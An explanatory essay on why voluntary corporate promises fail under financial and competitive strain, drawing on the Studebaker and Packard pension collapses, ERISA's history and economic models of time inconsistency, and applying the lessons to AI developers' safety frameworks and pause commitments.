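# Why voluntary corporate promises fail under financial stress, and what that implies for AI safety commitments

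## What counts as a voluntary corporate promise, and what can back it up?

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes without being legally required to. Some of these promises later gain legal force through a contract or a statute. In the United States, employer pensions are the longest-running large example. Langbein (2023), in *ERISA's Role in the Demise of Defined Benefit Pension Plans*, traces them to a plan that American Express set up in 1875 and says they spread among large firms in the decade or so after the mid-1940s. Many employers later underfunded their plans, cut them or abandoned them. Congress responded in 1974 with the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which regulates private pensions.

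Since about 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised to test models for severe dangers, hold back unsafe ones and let outsiders check their work. Keeping these promises costs money and takes time, which matters in a fast-moving industry.

In both pensions and AI safety, a company may keep a promise that has become expensive because of good intentions or because of a backstop. A backstop is any arrangement that fulfills the promise, or compensates the people who relied on it, when the company cannot or will not keep it. Few authors discuss pensions and AI together, so the comparisons between them below do not come from a cited source.

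### What an employer promises in a pension plan

In a defined-benefit plan, the employer, or sponsor, promises a pension set by a formula and must adjust its contributions to fund it. The Department of Labor's *What You Should Know About Your Retirement Plan* gives a simple formula: 1 percent of a worker's average salary over the last five years, times years of service. A worker who retires after 30 years with an average salary of $60,000 would receive 1% × $60,000 × 30, or $18,000 a year for life.

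The plan's liability is what those future payments are worth today. Suppose the actuary expects the plan to make 20 annual payments and assumes its assets will earn 5 percent a year. The liability is then about $224,000. If the plan holds $168,000 in assets for this worker, it is $56,000 short, and its funding ratio (assets divided by liability) is 75 percent.

If the actuary lowers the assumed return to 4 percent, the liability rises to about $245,000 and the funding ratio drops to 69 percent, even though the fund holds as much money as before. Adding three years to the retiree's life has roughly the same effect. Langbein names inflation, investment returns and longevity as the sponsor's three main risks, and notes that a single worker's pension can take six or seven decades to earn, fund and pay out. An employer can therefore make the promise in good faith and still find it ruinous forty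 years later.

Vesting is when a worker's earned pension becomes a legal right that the worker keeps after leaving the job. Under current US rules, a defined-benefit plan may make workers wait five years for any right to employer-funded benefits, or phase the right in between the third and seventh years. But vesting doesn't ensure that the fund has enough money to pay. After the carmaker Studebaker closed its Indiana factory in 1963, roughly 4,000 workers with vested pensions received about 15 percent of what they had earned.

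### What a developer promises in a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with such a framework. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks share a basic structure in which the developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits to running tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and states what it will do if the model has.

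A promise with that structure is an if-then commitment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a key part of these frameworks. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to provide them.

In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to extract that advice, and that the developer store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither deploy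 the model nor keep it. This fallback is a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards are not ready.

The "if" is hard to measure. An ideal test would ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can responsibly run that test, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards due when the capability looks near. Pension actuaries also work from estimates, but they produce a funding ratio that outsiders can follow from year to year. There is no agreed figure for how much of its promised safety work an AI developer has ready.

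### How firmly a promise binds

Promises range from those a company can drop at no legal cost to those a court or regulator will enforce.

A statement of intent is the weakest kind of voluntary promise. Before formal pension plans became common, managers awarded annuities to some retiring employees at their own discretion, "like the proverbial gold watch" (Langbein), and workers had no means of demanding one. The nearest AI case is the accord that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, engage an independent external auditor and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). As of the next day, the White House had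 announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

A published policy gives people something definite to rely on, but the company may amend it. The rate at which workers earn future pension benefits is one such policy. In a Department of Labor example, a plan credits $5 of monthly pension for each year of service through 2013, then $4 for each year from 2014. Workers keep what they earned at the old rate, and the employer must generally give 45 days' notice of a significant cut.

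Safety frameworks are the AI equivalent, and developers do amend them. Zhu found nine versions of Anthropic's framework, and 75 percent of the changes Zhu traced across seven developers' frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. Workers with pensions are better protected against amendments than the public is, because an employer can reduce only the benefits they have not yet earned. Nothing vests under a safety framework, so unless another rule prevents it, a developer can withdraw a safeguard the day before it would have applied.

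With an enforceable contract, the other side can go to court. Some pension plans cover many employers in one trade, and there a union contract fixes what each employer pays in; Langbein's example is 50 cents per hour worked. It matters exactly what the contract covers. Trustees, half of them chosen by the union and half by the employers, set the pension itself, so for decades an employer that had paid its 50 cents had kept its word even if the fund ran short. (Congress changed this in 1980 for employers that leave an underfunded plan.)

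No AI example clearly fits this class. The closest are the agreements described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), which allow CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate models before and after their public release. These may not qualify, because an agreement belongs in this class only if somebody can enforce it.

A duty set by statute binds a company whether or not it still agrees. No law requires an employer to offer a pension, as the Department of Labor's *FAQs about Retirement Plans and ERISA* explains, but once workers have accrued benefits, ERISA forbids the sponsor to reduce them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework but largely lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards in it. If they materially modify the framework,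 they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

### How promises fail

Sometimes a company cannot pay what it promised. Many private pension plans were bankrupt by the start of the Great Depression, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1984). In it, the lawyer Michael Gordon links the plans' insecurity to weak financing, unsound actuarial work and inadequate legal safeguards. The railroads' plans fared so badly that the federal government effectively took them over.

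A company may also be able to pay and choose not to. Under the original ERISA, the federal pension insurer could recover at most 30 percent of a sponsor's net worth when a plan ended short of money. A healthy company whose insured shortfall exceeded that share therefore had a reason to end its plan and leave the insurer with the rest.

Whether an AI developer cannot keep a promise or will not keep it depends on more than its finances. A developer with ample cash may be unable to provide a promised safeguard because nobody knows how to build it. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem with no guaranteed timetable. A pause commitment requires only waiting, so a solvent developer that breaks one has usually chosen to, even if it might have lost many customers or investors by waiting.

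Rewriting the terms of a promise before they bind is harder to catch than breaking them, because there is no breach. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records this change and notes that the company explained it. The paper also gives reasons not to read every deletion as a retreat. A developer may have learned that its original threshold was badly placed, and its internal practice may be stricter or looser than its published policy. Outsiders struggle to tell which has happened without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

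Finally, a promise's terms may never have covered the situation in question. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the commitments seven AI companies made in July 2023 applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could release a model that equalled the best then available without being bound by the commitments. Similarly, before ERISA, an employer could include a term in its pension plan limiting its responsibility if the fund ran short, unless a union contract prevented it. Workers who thought they had been promised a pension then had a legal claim only to whatever was in the fund.

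### Running out of money and losing to rivals

Companies break promises under two kinds of strain that are easily confused. A company in financial distress is short of cash or credit, while one under competitive pressure is solvent but loses ground to rivals by keeping its word.

When a company is in financial distress, the beneficiaries of its promise compete with banks, suppliers and other creditors for its money. By then, management's sincerity matters little compared with whether anyone had already put money beyond the reach of the company and its other creditors. Langbein explains that a pension reserve on the employer's own books would have stayed under the employer's control and been open to its other creditors in insolvency, which is why tax law steered pension money into separate trusts.

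A trust gives a promise much less protection against competition, when keeping the promise means losing business. American carmakers avoided that loss for a while because their union demanded similar pensions from all of them. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler shared about 90 percent of the market and could build the expense into the price of a car. This protection ended when foreign competition grew and the unions weakened.

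AI developers have no such arrangement to lose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, so when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. If that is right, the remedy has to raise the cost for every laboratory at once, and a rule that leaves out an important competitor may not last long.

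One strain can also lead to the other, because a firm that loses sales for long enough runs out of cash. The timing of a common rule therefore matters a good deal. It can stop rivals from undercutting a careful company, but it doesn't provide money to pay anyone once that company is insolvent.

### The kinds of backstop

Congress used most of the following devices in ERISA. The companies that signed the September 2026 accord accepted one of them, outside audit.

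- Money set aside: assets in a trust that the company cannot spend and its other creditors cannot seize.
- Independent trustees: people outside management who control those assets and must act for the beneficiaries.
- Disclosure and audit: regular reports on whether the company is keeping the promise, with outsiders checking them.
- Limits on amendment: a rule that the company may change its promise for the future but may not take back what people have already earned.
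- Claims on owners: a right to collect from the company, or from those who own it, when the money set aside falls short.
- Insurance: a fund that collects premiums from many companies and pays when one defaults, as the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, or PBGC, does up to a legal limit for private US pensions.
- A regulator: a public body with the power to set minimum standards, inspect and penalize.

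## How did Packard and Studebaker workers lose their pensions?

Packard workers in Detroit lost pensions in 1958, and Studebaker workers in South Bend, Indiana, lost pensions under the same carmaker in 1964. In *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*, Wooten (2001) reports from archival research that the company outlived the pension plan and that the union had helped decide how much risk its members would carry. Popular accounts, which mostly cover South Bend, tend instead to describe a company that went under and took its workers' pensions with it.

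### What the 1950 agreement promised

Studebaker's hourly workers first got a pension plan on November 1, 1950, under the company's contract with the United Auto Workers (UAW). Starting at age 65, the plan promised them $1.50 a month for each year of service, up to a maximum of $45 a month for 30 years. It also promised workers with 25 years of service at least $100 a month, including Social Security.

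The plan gave workers credit for years they had worked before it existed. Otherwise a 64-year-old with three decades at the factory would have retired a year later on $1.50 a month. But nobody had set money aside for those earlier years, so the plan began with a past-service liability, the debt created when a new plan or benefit increase also covers work already done. Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana puts this debt at close to $25 million in *Unemployment Among Older Workers* (1971), the record of a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing in South Bend.

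Employers could limit their responsibility for pensions before ERISA, and this plan made Studebaker liable only for its contributions to the trust. Clifford MacMillan, Studebaker's former vice president for industrial relations, told the Senate hearing that "there was no agreement that the company would provide pensions." He also said that the terms for ending the plan had been in it since the first negotiation, and that the plan differed very little from those at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler.

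Many workers believed the company had promised them pensions. MacMillan acknowledged that people in the room felt this way, and said that both company and union had tried to explain the arrangement. As a former executive, MacMillan had an obvious interest in calling this a misunderstanding, but was right about the law. Merton Bernstein, a law professor at Ohio State University and a fierce critic of private pensions, told the same hearing that workers could not claim a company's general assets, only contributions that it owed the fund but had not made.

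### Why the fund stayed short

Studebaker was to pay off the past-service debt over 30 years, but the plan lasted only 14. As with a mortgage, the early payments would go mostly to interest. If the fund earned 3 percent a year, for example, paying off $25 million in equal installments would take about $1.28 million a year, and the company would still owe about $16 million after 14 years of punctual payments. The plan would therefore have ended far short of full funding even if benefits had never been raised.

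The company and the union raised benefits about five times, by MacMillan's count. By the end, the rate was $2.50 a month for each credited year, including years before 1950. For a worker who already had 20 years of service when the plan began, the pension for those years rose from $30 a month to $50, though the company had not finished paying for the original $30. MacMillan compared the process to the puzzle about a frog in a well that jumps up three feet and slides back two.

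Studebaker contributed roughly $30 million over the life of the plan, a little over $2 million a year on average, but each benefit increase added to the debt those payments were meant to clear. The parties changed the plan's terms in 1953, 1955, 1959 and 1961. Funding an increase agreed at the end of 1961 over 30 years would have taken until 1991, but the plan ended in 1964.

Tax law made faster funding less attractive by limiting how much an employer could deduct for past-service contributions. Bernstein complained to the Senate committee that the Internal Revenue Service worried about plans funding too quickly, because contributions reduced tax revenue. The Service required an employer to pay only for pensions earned by current work and the interest on the past-service debt, never the debt itself. On a $25 million debt at 3 percent, an employer could pay $750,000 in interest every year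 and still owe the full $25 million. Studebaker's 30-year schedule was strict by comparison. Bernstein called the plan one of the best of its time and credited the UAW as one of the few unions that insisted on mandatory funding.

Studebaker's pension plan failed because it needed the South Bend factory to stay open until at least 1980, and the factory closed before then. Some of the usual causes of pension failure were absent. Chase Manhattan Bank managed the money, under instructions to buy only bonds, government securities and stocks on an approved list. The fund could not buy Studebaker shares, so it did not lose money when they fell. According to MacMillan, investment returns added more than $7 million to the company's contributions, and the company kept contributing in years of heavy losses.

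### Packard's plan ends first

Studebaker merged with Packard, another struggling company, in 1954. Both were independent carmakers, a group whose market share fell from 19 percent after the Second World War to 7 percent by the time Studebaker closed, according to EBSCO's *Studebaker Announces Plans to Abandon U.S. Auto Production*.

Past-service debt is a particular problem for a shrinking company. Layoffs reduce its pension contributions for current work but not for past work, which is already done, so fewer workers building fewer cars have to earn the same payment.

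A closed plant is the extreme case. Its workers no longer earn new benefits, but the company still owes pensions for their past work and has to pay them with money earned at its other factories. After Packard's Detroit plant shut, that money had to come from South Bend.

The company could get rid of this bill through a plan termination, which formally ends a pension plan and divides its assets among those it owes. The contract required the company only to make contributions, and a termination would stop them. In 1958 the plan split into a Studebaker part and a Packard part, and the Packard part ended within days.

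The union was divided over this, and the Studebaker local in South Bend sided with management. Its members' jobs depended on a company that was already losing money, and each dollar that went to Detroit made those jobs less secure. Separating the two groups also protected the money held for South Bend from Packard's shortfall. To the Packard workers, this must have looked like a betrayal, but the South Bend local faced a real conflict because the active workers at one plant were paying for the retirees of another.

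A settlement eventually gave Packard retirees 85 percent of their pensions. A plan dividing its assets normally paid retirees first, so a fund that couldn't pay them in full would have had little or nothing left for people who had earned pensions but not yet retired. At the 1971 hearing, Bernstein called the Packard shutdown worse than Studebaker's. Bernstein also cited a follow-up study in which the great majority of Packard workers over 40 failed to find another job with pension coverage.

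### Who got what in 1964

On December 9, 1963, Studebaker announced that it would stop making cars in South Bend. Helen Madick, who had worked there for 32 years, told the Senate committee that employees heard about it on the noon news. By the end of 1964 nearly everyone in the plan had lost their job. The company and the union signed a termination agreement in October, and the plan ended on November 1, 1964. (The PBGC, the federal pension insurer, dates the termination to 1963, the year of the announcement.)

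The plan's rules determined the order of claims. Retirees and workers who had reached 60 and qualified for a pension came first. The fund spent $21,555,000 to buy them annuities, insurance contracts that would pay their pensions for life. Workers between 40 and 60 with vested rights came next and shared the remaining $2,447,931, which left nothing for everyone else.

| Group | What they received | How many people |
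|---|---|---|
| Retirees and eligible workers aged 60 or over | Full pension | About 3,600 (PBGC); 4,626 (MacMillan) |
| Vested workers aged 40 to 59 | A lump sum worth about 15 percent of the pension they had earned | Roughly 4,000 (PBGC); 4,080 (MacMillan) |
| Workers under 40 or without enough service | Nothing | 2,900 (Hartke); "thousands" (PBGC) |

The average lump sum came to about $600, or ten months of the $60 monthly pension that a worker with 24 years of service would have received. The company and union sent out about 4,550 notices. About a month before the deadline, they still had not found 115 of the people who had left. After an appeal through the news media, all but 13 had been found.

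If the $2.45 million that the vested workers received was 15 percent of the pensions they had earned, they had earned about $16.3 million and lost nearly $14 million of it. The fund had about $24 million to distribute at the end, around 63 percent of what it needed to pay the pensioners and the vested workers in full. Had the plan divided the money in proportion to what each person was owed, everyone in those two groups would have received about 63 cents on the dollar. Instead, it paid people over 60 in full first, and the vested workers next in line lost 85 percent of what they had earned.

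Thirty years' service earned a worker a pension of $75 a month. A worker with that service who turned 60 in October 1964 got the pension, while one who turned 60 that December got a lump sum equivalent to about $11 a month. A worker of 39 got nothing, even after working there since leaving school.

One reason for this ranking is that retirees could not go back to work, while younger people had time to earn another pension. But many in the middle group did not have good job prospects either. Frank Fahey, a Notre Dame professor who followed the laid-off workers, told the Senate committee that four months after the shutdown, 26 percent of those under 35 were unemployed, compared with 58 percent of those in their fifties and 85 percent of those 60 and over. Unemployment in South Bend was only 2.4 percent at the time. An employer's pension plan is most likely to fail when the employer closes,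 so its members can lose their wages and their pensions together.

The sources disagree most about the number of pensioners. MacMillan's 4,626 may include everyone who drew a pension over the plan's 14 years, some of whom would have died by 1964, while the PBGC's 3,600 appears to count only those still living. With 3,600, the three groups add up to about 10,600, close to the approximately 11,000 plan members reported by South Bend's congressman, John Brademas. BenefitsPRO's *ERISA's mid-life crisis* (2014) reports that more than 4,000 workers saw their pensions "go up in smoke", which matches the number who got 15 percent but leaves out the 2,900 who got nothing.

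### The company outlived the plan

The Studebaker Corporation stayed in business after its pension plan defaulted. It closed its South Bend factory but kept making cars outside the United States until 1966, and Wooten points out that it owned profitable businesses it had acquired while its car operations were declining. EBSCO's account incorrectly says that employees lost their benefits "when the company shut down".

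Hartke pressed Bernstein on this at the hearing, asking in effect whether it mattered how rich the company was or how much cash it held elsewhere. Bernstein said it didn't, so long as the company had made the contributions due. The car business probably could not have covered the shortfall. The corporation as a whole perhaps could have, over time, but it had never promised to. So the closure does not fit neatly among companies that cannot pay what they promised, or among those that can pay and refuse.

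The workers already had an enforceable contract, a strong union, an outside trustee, and a fund the company couldn't touch. These protected the $24 million in the fund but gave no one a claim to the roughly $14 million it was short. A better-run trust would have made little difference, but a right to collect the shortfall from the surviving corporation might have helped a great deal.

### Higher benefits or a safer fund

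The UAW knew about the risk. Its president, Reuther, had seen what happened at Packard in 1958, which Wooten says convinced him that the union had to protect members against default. Yet the union negotiated further changes to the Studebaker plan in 1959 and 1961, as part of a series of benefit increases that added to an unpaid debt. The union could choose between larger pensions and better-funded ones, and after Packard it is hard to see its choice of larger pensions as an oversight.

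MacMillan said the plan's worst mistake was the repeated benefit increases. Without them, MacMillan said, the money would have gone further, though the people who fared best would have received less. MacMillan described the increases as a compromise between the company and the union, despite having been on the company's side in the negotiations. The company had reason to favor them because a promise of higher pensions, paid for over 30 years, costs much less in the first year than a wage increase of the same value.

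The arithmetic supports MacMillan. If every pension in 1964 had been a tenth smaller and the fund had held the same amount of money, the annuities would have cost about $2.2 million less, nearly doubling what remained for the vested workers under 60. Those workers would have received about 31 percent of a slightly smaller pension, instead of the 15 percent they actually received. Raising benefits without funding them therefore moved money from younger members to older ones if the plan ended early, whether or not anyone intended it, because the plan applied the increases to past service and paid the oldest people first.

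The union can be judged too harshly, however. Workers who retired in the 1950s needed the money then, and the higher rates did reach them. If South Bend had stayed open into the 1990s and the parties had stopped adding to the debt, the fund could have paid the younger workers as well. Faster funding would also have put more strain on a struggling company and might have closed the factory sooner. MacMillan noted that without the plan some 8,000 people would have had nothing. But the younger workers did not have a clear account of the bet the union was making with their pensions, or at least not one they understood.

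MacMillan mentioned the alternative of buying each worker an annuity every year to cover the pension earned that year. If the company closed, workers would keep the annuities it had already bought them. But a decent pension takes years to build up this way, and the insurance company keeps part of the investment profit. Annuities would have done little for workers about to retire in 1950, whom the pension plan was most urgently meant to help.

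### How the closure put pension insurance before Congress

Packard's workers had fared worse in 1958, but their losses led to no federal bill. By the time Studebaker closed its South Bend plant, the UAW had a proposal. In the early 1960s its staff had developed a scheme for "pension reinsurance", in which a common fund would cover the shortfall when a plan ended without enough money. Union staff had warned in 1962 that insurance could create new problems. The idea still appealed to a union that had just chosen benefits over funding, because it offered members more security without asking them to give up the next increase.

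Wooten argues that the closure gave the union a chance to put default risk on the legislative agenda. The company was familiar, it had thousands of workers in one town, many with decades of service, and the outcome could be summarized in one figure, 15 percent. Hartke, whose state had lost the factory, introduced a reinsurance bill, S. 1575, in 1965. That April, the UAW's actuarial consultant, Howard Young, presented a paper to the Chicago Actuaries Club that outlined the bill and worked through its technical problems. Hartke had the paper printed in the Congressional Record in September, according to the Pension Research Council's *Guaranty Fund for Private Pension* (2015).

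The bill waited about 17 months for a hearing, which was held on August 15, 1966. The hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Federal Reinsurance of Private Pension Plans* (1966), includes submissions from the National Association of Manufacturers and large employers such as AT&T, United Air Lines and the tire maker Firestone. Congress did not pass the bill. In 1967 Senator Jacob Javits of New York introduced a broader pension reform bill, and Hartke kept introducing insurance bills in each new Congress. In 1970 Hartke tried and failed to attach one to a law protecting the customers of failed Wall Street firms, arguing that people who work for a living deserved the same guarantee.

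When Hartke brought the Senate subcommittee to South Bend in June 1971, the local UAW came with several thousand signatures in favor of pension insurance. Brademas, citing Reuther's successor Leonard Woodcock, said that 20 plans covering about 4,500 UAW members had ended in 1970 alone. Hartke said that close to 500 plans were failing across the country each year. Most were far smaller than Studebaker's.

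The union started the debate but did not control its outcome. In a later book on ERISA, Wooten describes a campaign to win over the press and the public that overwhelmed both organized labor and business, and persuaded Javits's colleagues to support comprehensive reform. Congress passed ERISA in September 1974, almost ten years after the Studebaker plan ended. The law included an insurance program that grew out of the UAW's idea, but it did not restore the pensions lost at Studebaker.

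## Why do firms under stress break promises they meant to keep?

Studebaker left workers short without breaking a legal promise. In less clear-cut cases, a company makes a sincere commitment, then looks for a way out when conditions worsen, sometimes under the same managers. Economists have several explanations for this, most of which don't assume that anyone lied.

### A promise costs most after it has worked

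A pension promise benefits the employer years before the employer has to pay. Suppose a worker gives up $4,000 a year in wages for 30 years in return for a pension that will cost the employer $100,000. Ignoring interest, the employer saves $120,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead, so it has good reason to make the promise. By the time the worker retires, the employer has already saved the $120,000, and breaking the promise would save it another $100,000.

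Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the standard analysis in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, which is about governments. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never put up dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible policy, so they build there and army engineers then put up the levees.

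The mathematics takes two periods. Let S be the policymaker's objective, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and p₂ what the policymaker does in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period and then chooses the best p₂ will satisfy

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance has an extra term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

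This term measures how the expected second-period policy changes what people do in the first period, and how much that change matters. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so the policymaker ignores the term. The two choices agree only if the term is zero. In the pension example, x₁ is the worker's decision to accept lower wages and p₂ is the pension the employer actually pays, so the term is far from zero.

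Firms need not be short-sighted to break promises they meant to keep. In Kydland and Prescott's model, a policymaker who considers the whole future at every step still gets a worse result than a fixed rule would give. Their argument is not about companies, but a commitment to pause AI development creates a similar problem, because the developer gains trust when it makes the promise and bears the cost later, when it has a model ready to sell.

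The temptation to break a promise is greatest when the other side has invested in something it cannot use elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) argue that one side can try to seize the return on the other's investment, and that going to court over it is often expensive and ineffective. A worker who has spent twenty years learning one factory's machines has made such an investment, and so has a company that has built a factory beside one union's members.

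People make and keep long-term promises all the time, although this reasoning, taken alone, implies that nobody should believe them. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines how parties protect such bargains through reciprocal acts, including the exchange of "hostages", things of value that a party stands to lose if it reneges. A pension trust offers similar protection because the company hands over the money before it is tempted to break its promise. But a hostage deters a breach only if its holder would keep it afterwards, and a trust doesn't protect money the company has yet to pay in.

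### The option to walk away

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, however little it is worth by then. A sponsor that can hand over an underfunded plan and owe nothing more has a similar right. If L is the value of the benefits owed and A is everything that can be collected to pay for them, the sponsor's gain from walking away is

max(L − A, 0),

which is the shortfall if there is one, and zero otherwise. At Studebaker it was the roughly $14 million that the vested workers lost. After 1974 most of that cost would have fallen on the PBGC.

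In *Financial Valuation of PBGC Insurance with Market-Implied Default Probabilities*, Van Binsbergen, Novy-Marx and Rauh credit this view of pension insurance to work by Sharpe, Merton and Treynor in 1976 and 1977. Sharpe and Treynor used single-period models in which the plan terminates at the end of the period.

The option gains value as the sponsor weakens, even if the pension fund doesn't change. Under the original ERISA, A was the fund plus up to 30 percent of the sponsor's net worth. Suppose a plan owes $100 million and holds $80 million. Over the next year, the fund and the sponsor's net worth will either both rise or both fall, with equal odds, the fund by $10 million and the net worth by $60 million.

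| Sponsor's net worth today | A today | Payoff today | Payoff after a good year | Payoff after a bad year | Average payoff in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $200 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | $110 million | 0 | 0 | $18 million | $9 million |
| $60 million | $98 million | $2 million | 0 | $30 million | $15 million |

Pricing the option properly would require discounting these payoffs and adjusting the odds for risk. The weakest sponsor could gain $2 million by walking away now, but would gain more on average by waiting. The option also gives sponsors a reason to take more risk. If the middle sponsor moved the fund into riskier assets that rose or fell by $20 million, its average payoff would rise from $9 million to $14 million, because somebody else would absorb the bigger loss.

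Marcus (1987), in *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance*, valued a sponsor's option to end its pension plan at any time, but only once. In the base case, the fund and the claim on the sponsor together exactly cover the benefits, both sides tend to grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them swings by about 22 percent a year. The option is still worth 18 percent of the benefits, but the sponsor should use it only when the assets have fallen to 61 percent of what the plan owes. That may explain why a company would keep an underfunded plan it could profitably drop.

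The evidence that sponsors think this way is weaker than the theory. Marcus reports that virtually all terminations of underfunded plans resulted from bankruptcy, although the law seemed to let solvent companies terminate theirs too. When one solvent company, AlloyTek, tried to, the PBGC sued to stop it. Under their 1981 settlement, the PBGC took over the plan and AlloyTek agreed not to start another defined-benefit plan. Other economists suggested that solvent sponsors held back for fear of angering the government or their workers. Marcus doubted that workers' anger was a reason, since a company could give its workers a new plan of equal value and leave the PBGC with the bill for the old one.

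Investment choices also fit the theory poorly. Rauh's *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded plans put more of the pension fund into cash and government debt, while stronger companies with well-funded plans held more shares. The same pattern appeared within individual companies over time. If sponsors were gambling with the insurer's money, the weakest ones should hold the riskiest assets. Avoiding financial distress explained considerably more of their behavior than gambling did. So the option better explains what a failing sponsor gains by leaving than how its managers behave beforehand, when they may well be trying to save the company and their own jobs.

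### When the cash runs short

Managers trying to save a company still have to choose how to use its money. A dollar that goes into the pension fund cannot buy a machine, which matters most to a company that has trouble borrowing.

It is hard to show that pension contributions reduce investment, because a company in a declining industry may have both an underfunded plan and few projects worth paying for. Rauh addressed this problem using the legal funding rules in his 2004 thesis, *Pensions, corporate finance, and public policy* (the first chapter became a well-known 2006 article). Required contributions change sharply as a plan's funding changes, while a company's business prospects usually change gradually. For example, a rule might demand a large catch-up payment from a plan funded at 79 percent and none from a plan funded at 81 percent. The two companies probably have similar prospects,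 so if the first invests much less, the payment is the likely reason.

Rauh found that capital spending fell as mandatory pension contributions rose, especially at companies that showed signs of difficulty raising money, such as poor credit ratings. Rauh also found some evidence that competitors without defined-benefit plans made up part of the lost investment. A sponsor could lose ground to rivals because it was paying for old promises, as happened to Studebaker when Packard's retirees depended on its South Bend earnings.

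In *Threshold Events and Identification*, Bakke and Whited (2012) reexamined this evidence and traced the result to heavily underfunded companies, a small fraction of the sample. This seriously limits what we can conclude about ordinary sponsors, but it matters less here because heavily underfunded companies are the most likely to break their promises. In *Financing Constraints and the Cost of Capital*, Campbell, Dhaliwal and Schwartz (2012) similarly found that higher mandatory contributions raised the cost of capital only for companies that already had more trouble raising it from outside.

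Managers under this pressure can ask the government for relief. In a letter in the archives of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, consultants warned that new pension funding rules would probably increase job losses in the 2009 recession, and cited Rauh's research in support. The argument is self-interested but has real evidence behind it, and strictly enforcing a promise in a bad year may cause some current workers to lose their jobs.

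They can also get relief without asking, by changing the assumptions used to calculate the plan's reported debt. For some years, US plans had to calculate their liabilities twice, once with interest rates and life expectancies set by regulation and once with assumptions they chose. Kisser, Kiff and Soto (2016), in *Do pension plans strategically use regulatory freedom?*, compared the results for 11,963 plans. The regulated figure was 10 percent higher, and the gap was wider for underfunded plans, which tended to assume earlier deaths and higher discount rates.

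The lower figure reduced the cash that sponsors had to contribute. The published version, *Do Managers of U.S. Defined Benefit Pension Plan Sponsors Use Regulatory Freedom* (2017), reports that managers used the money for corporate investment. Managers also have motives other than distress for choosing flattering assumptions. Rauh's thesis includes a study with Daniel Bergstresser and Mihir Desai in which managers raised the return they expected on pension assets when they were preparing to buy another company or exercise their own stock options, two situations in which higher reported earnings are useful.

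### New owners and old promises

Some promises are never written into a contract. An employer may let workers expect secure jobs, for example, or pension increases when prices rise. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) argue that companies can make these implicit contracts because shareholders pick managers who will honor them even when breaking them would be profitable. Someone who spends 20 or 30 years rising through a company with its employees' help tends to become loyal to them. Workers who trust such a manager will accept lower pay early on in return for a reward later.

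A hostile takeover removes the manager. The buyer made none of the promises and can cut wages, close offices or dismiss older employees whose pay includes a reward for past work. In Shleifer and Summers' account, the savings from these cuts are a large part of why buyers pay more than the market price for a company's shares.

They support this with the example of a company worth $100 that has annual sales of $100, a payroll of $70, materials costing $20 and a profit of $10. If its managers wasted half the profit every year on projects worth only half their cost, the company's value would fall by 25 percent. Overpaying the workers by 5 percent would cost $3.50 a year and lower the value by 35 percent. Since payroll is so much larger than profit, a buyer can gain more from a small wage cut than from ending a great deal of waste. The example shows that such transfers could be large, but not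 that they explain most takeovers. Shleifer and Summers limit the argument to hostile deals, and they admit that it has trouble explaining friendly buyers who outbid a hostile one.

Researchers can test the theory with surplus pension assets. If a plan has more money than it needs for the benefits workers have earned so far, the sponsor can end it, pay for those benefits and keep the rest, which is called a reversion. *Overfunded Pension Plans, Early Termination, and Asset Allocation Strategies* (Fung and Chan, 1995) cites an estimate that US plans in 1987 held assets equal to 125.7 percent of their liabilities. At that ratio, a sponsor with $100 million in liabilities could take out $25.7 million without reducing any pension that workers had legally earned. Workers would lose only what they had expected the surplus to pay for.

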